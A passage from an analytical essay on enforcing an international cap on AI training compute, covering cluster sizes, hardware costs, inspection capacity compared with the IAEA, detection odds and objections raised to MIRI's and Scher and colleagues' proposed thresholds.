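A lower ceiling limits capability more strictly but is harder to enforce, because smaller clusters can exceed it and inspectors must watch more sites. To exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP within 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs about 290. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

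Cheaper and more efficient hardware also makes large clusters harder to find. The chips for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP now draw about 20 megawatts. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, the chips for the same run will draw less than 4 megawatts in five years, which is much easier to hide among ordinary industrial users.

Inspectors also have to deal with everyone who trains legally. If the pattern in Epoch AI's 2025 model counts also holds for smaller models, about 900 models were trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Each would have needed approval from two governments' inspectors on site, as would any failed runs and experiments of that size. Renting the hardware for a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $16,000 now and would cost about $2,200 in five years. By the power law, this price drop alone would multiply the number of people able to afford such a run by 2.7 to 7.3.

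The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspections on that scale would easily cover a few dozen developers with large data centers, but not thousands of small clusters. A chip's purpose is also harder to check than a sealed container of uranium.

A larger field also requires better detection. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of cheating and inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats. The chance that at least one cheat goes undetected is about 5 percent with ten developers and 11 percent with 23. To bring it back to 5 percent with 23 developers, inspectors would have to catch about 96 percent of cheats.

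### Objections to the draft

A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds objected on the forum LessWrong that 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on leading developers, so policymakers may dismiss it as extreme. The reader also suspected that political feasibility had determined the legal figures. One of the post's authors agreed that this partly explained the difference, since MIRI had concentrated on safety. MIRI's focus explains its lower number but doesn't make governments more likely to accept it.

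The other reader thought superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. No inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing such a limit. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute is needed and calls its threshold a gamble. If the reader is right, having fewer developers would not help either, because anyone with a single chip could try to build superintelligence.

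Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that controls should wait until the danger is clearer. They reply that chips will spread in the meantime and become harder to track, and that once a dangerous model exists, controls would also have to cover how people use finished models. The growth in affordable hardware supports the argument about tracking, whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction.

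Another objection is that leaving existing chips in place lets a country that abandons the treaty train a dangerous model quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more. They would still keep the chips because the world benefits from running today's models, and because they expect monitoring and the threat of enforcement, including military action as a last resort, to be enough. Both depend on political will, which they concede does not yet exist. They propose to build it in stages, starting with shared information and limited transparency between the United States and China.
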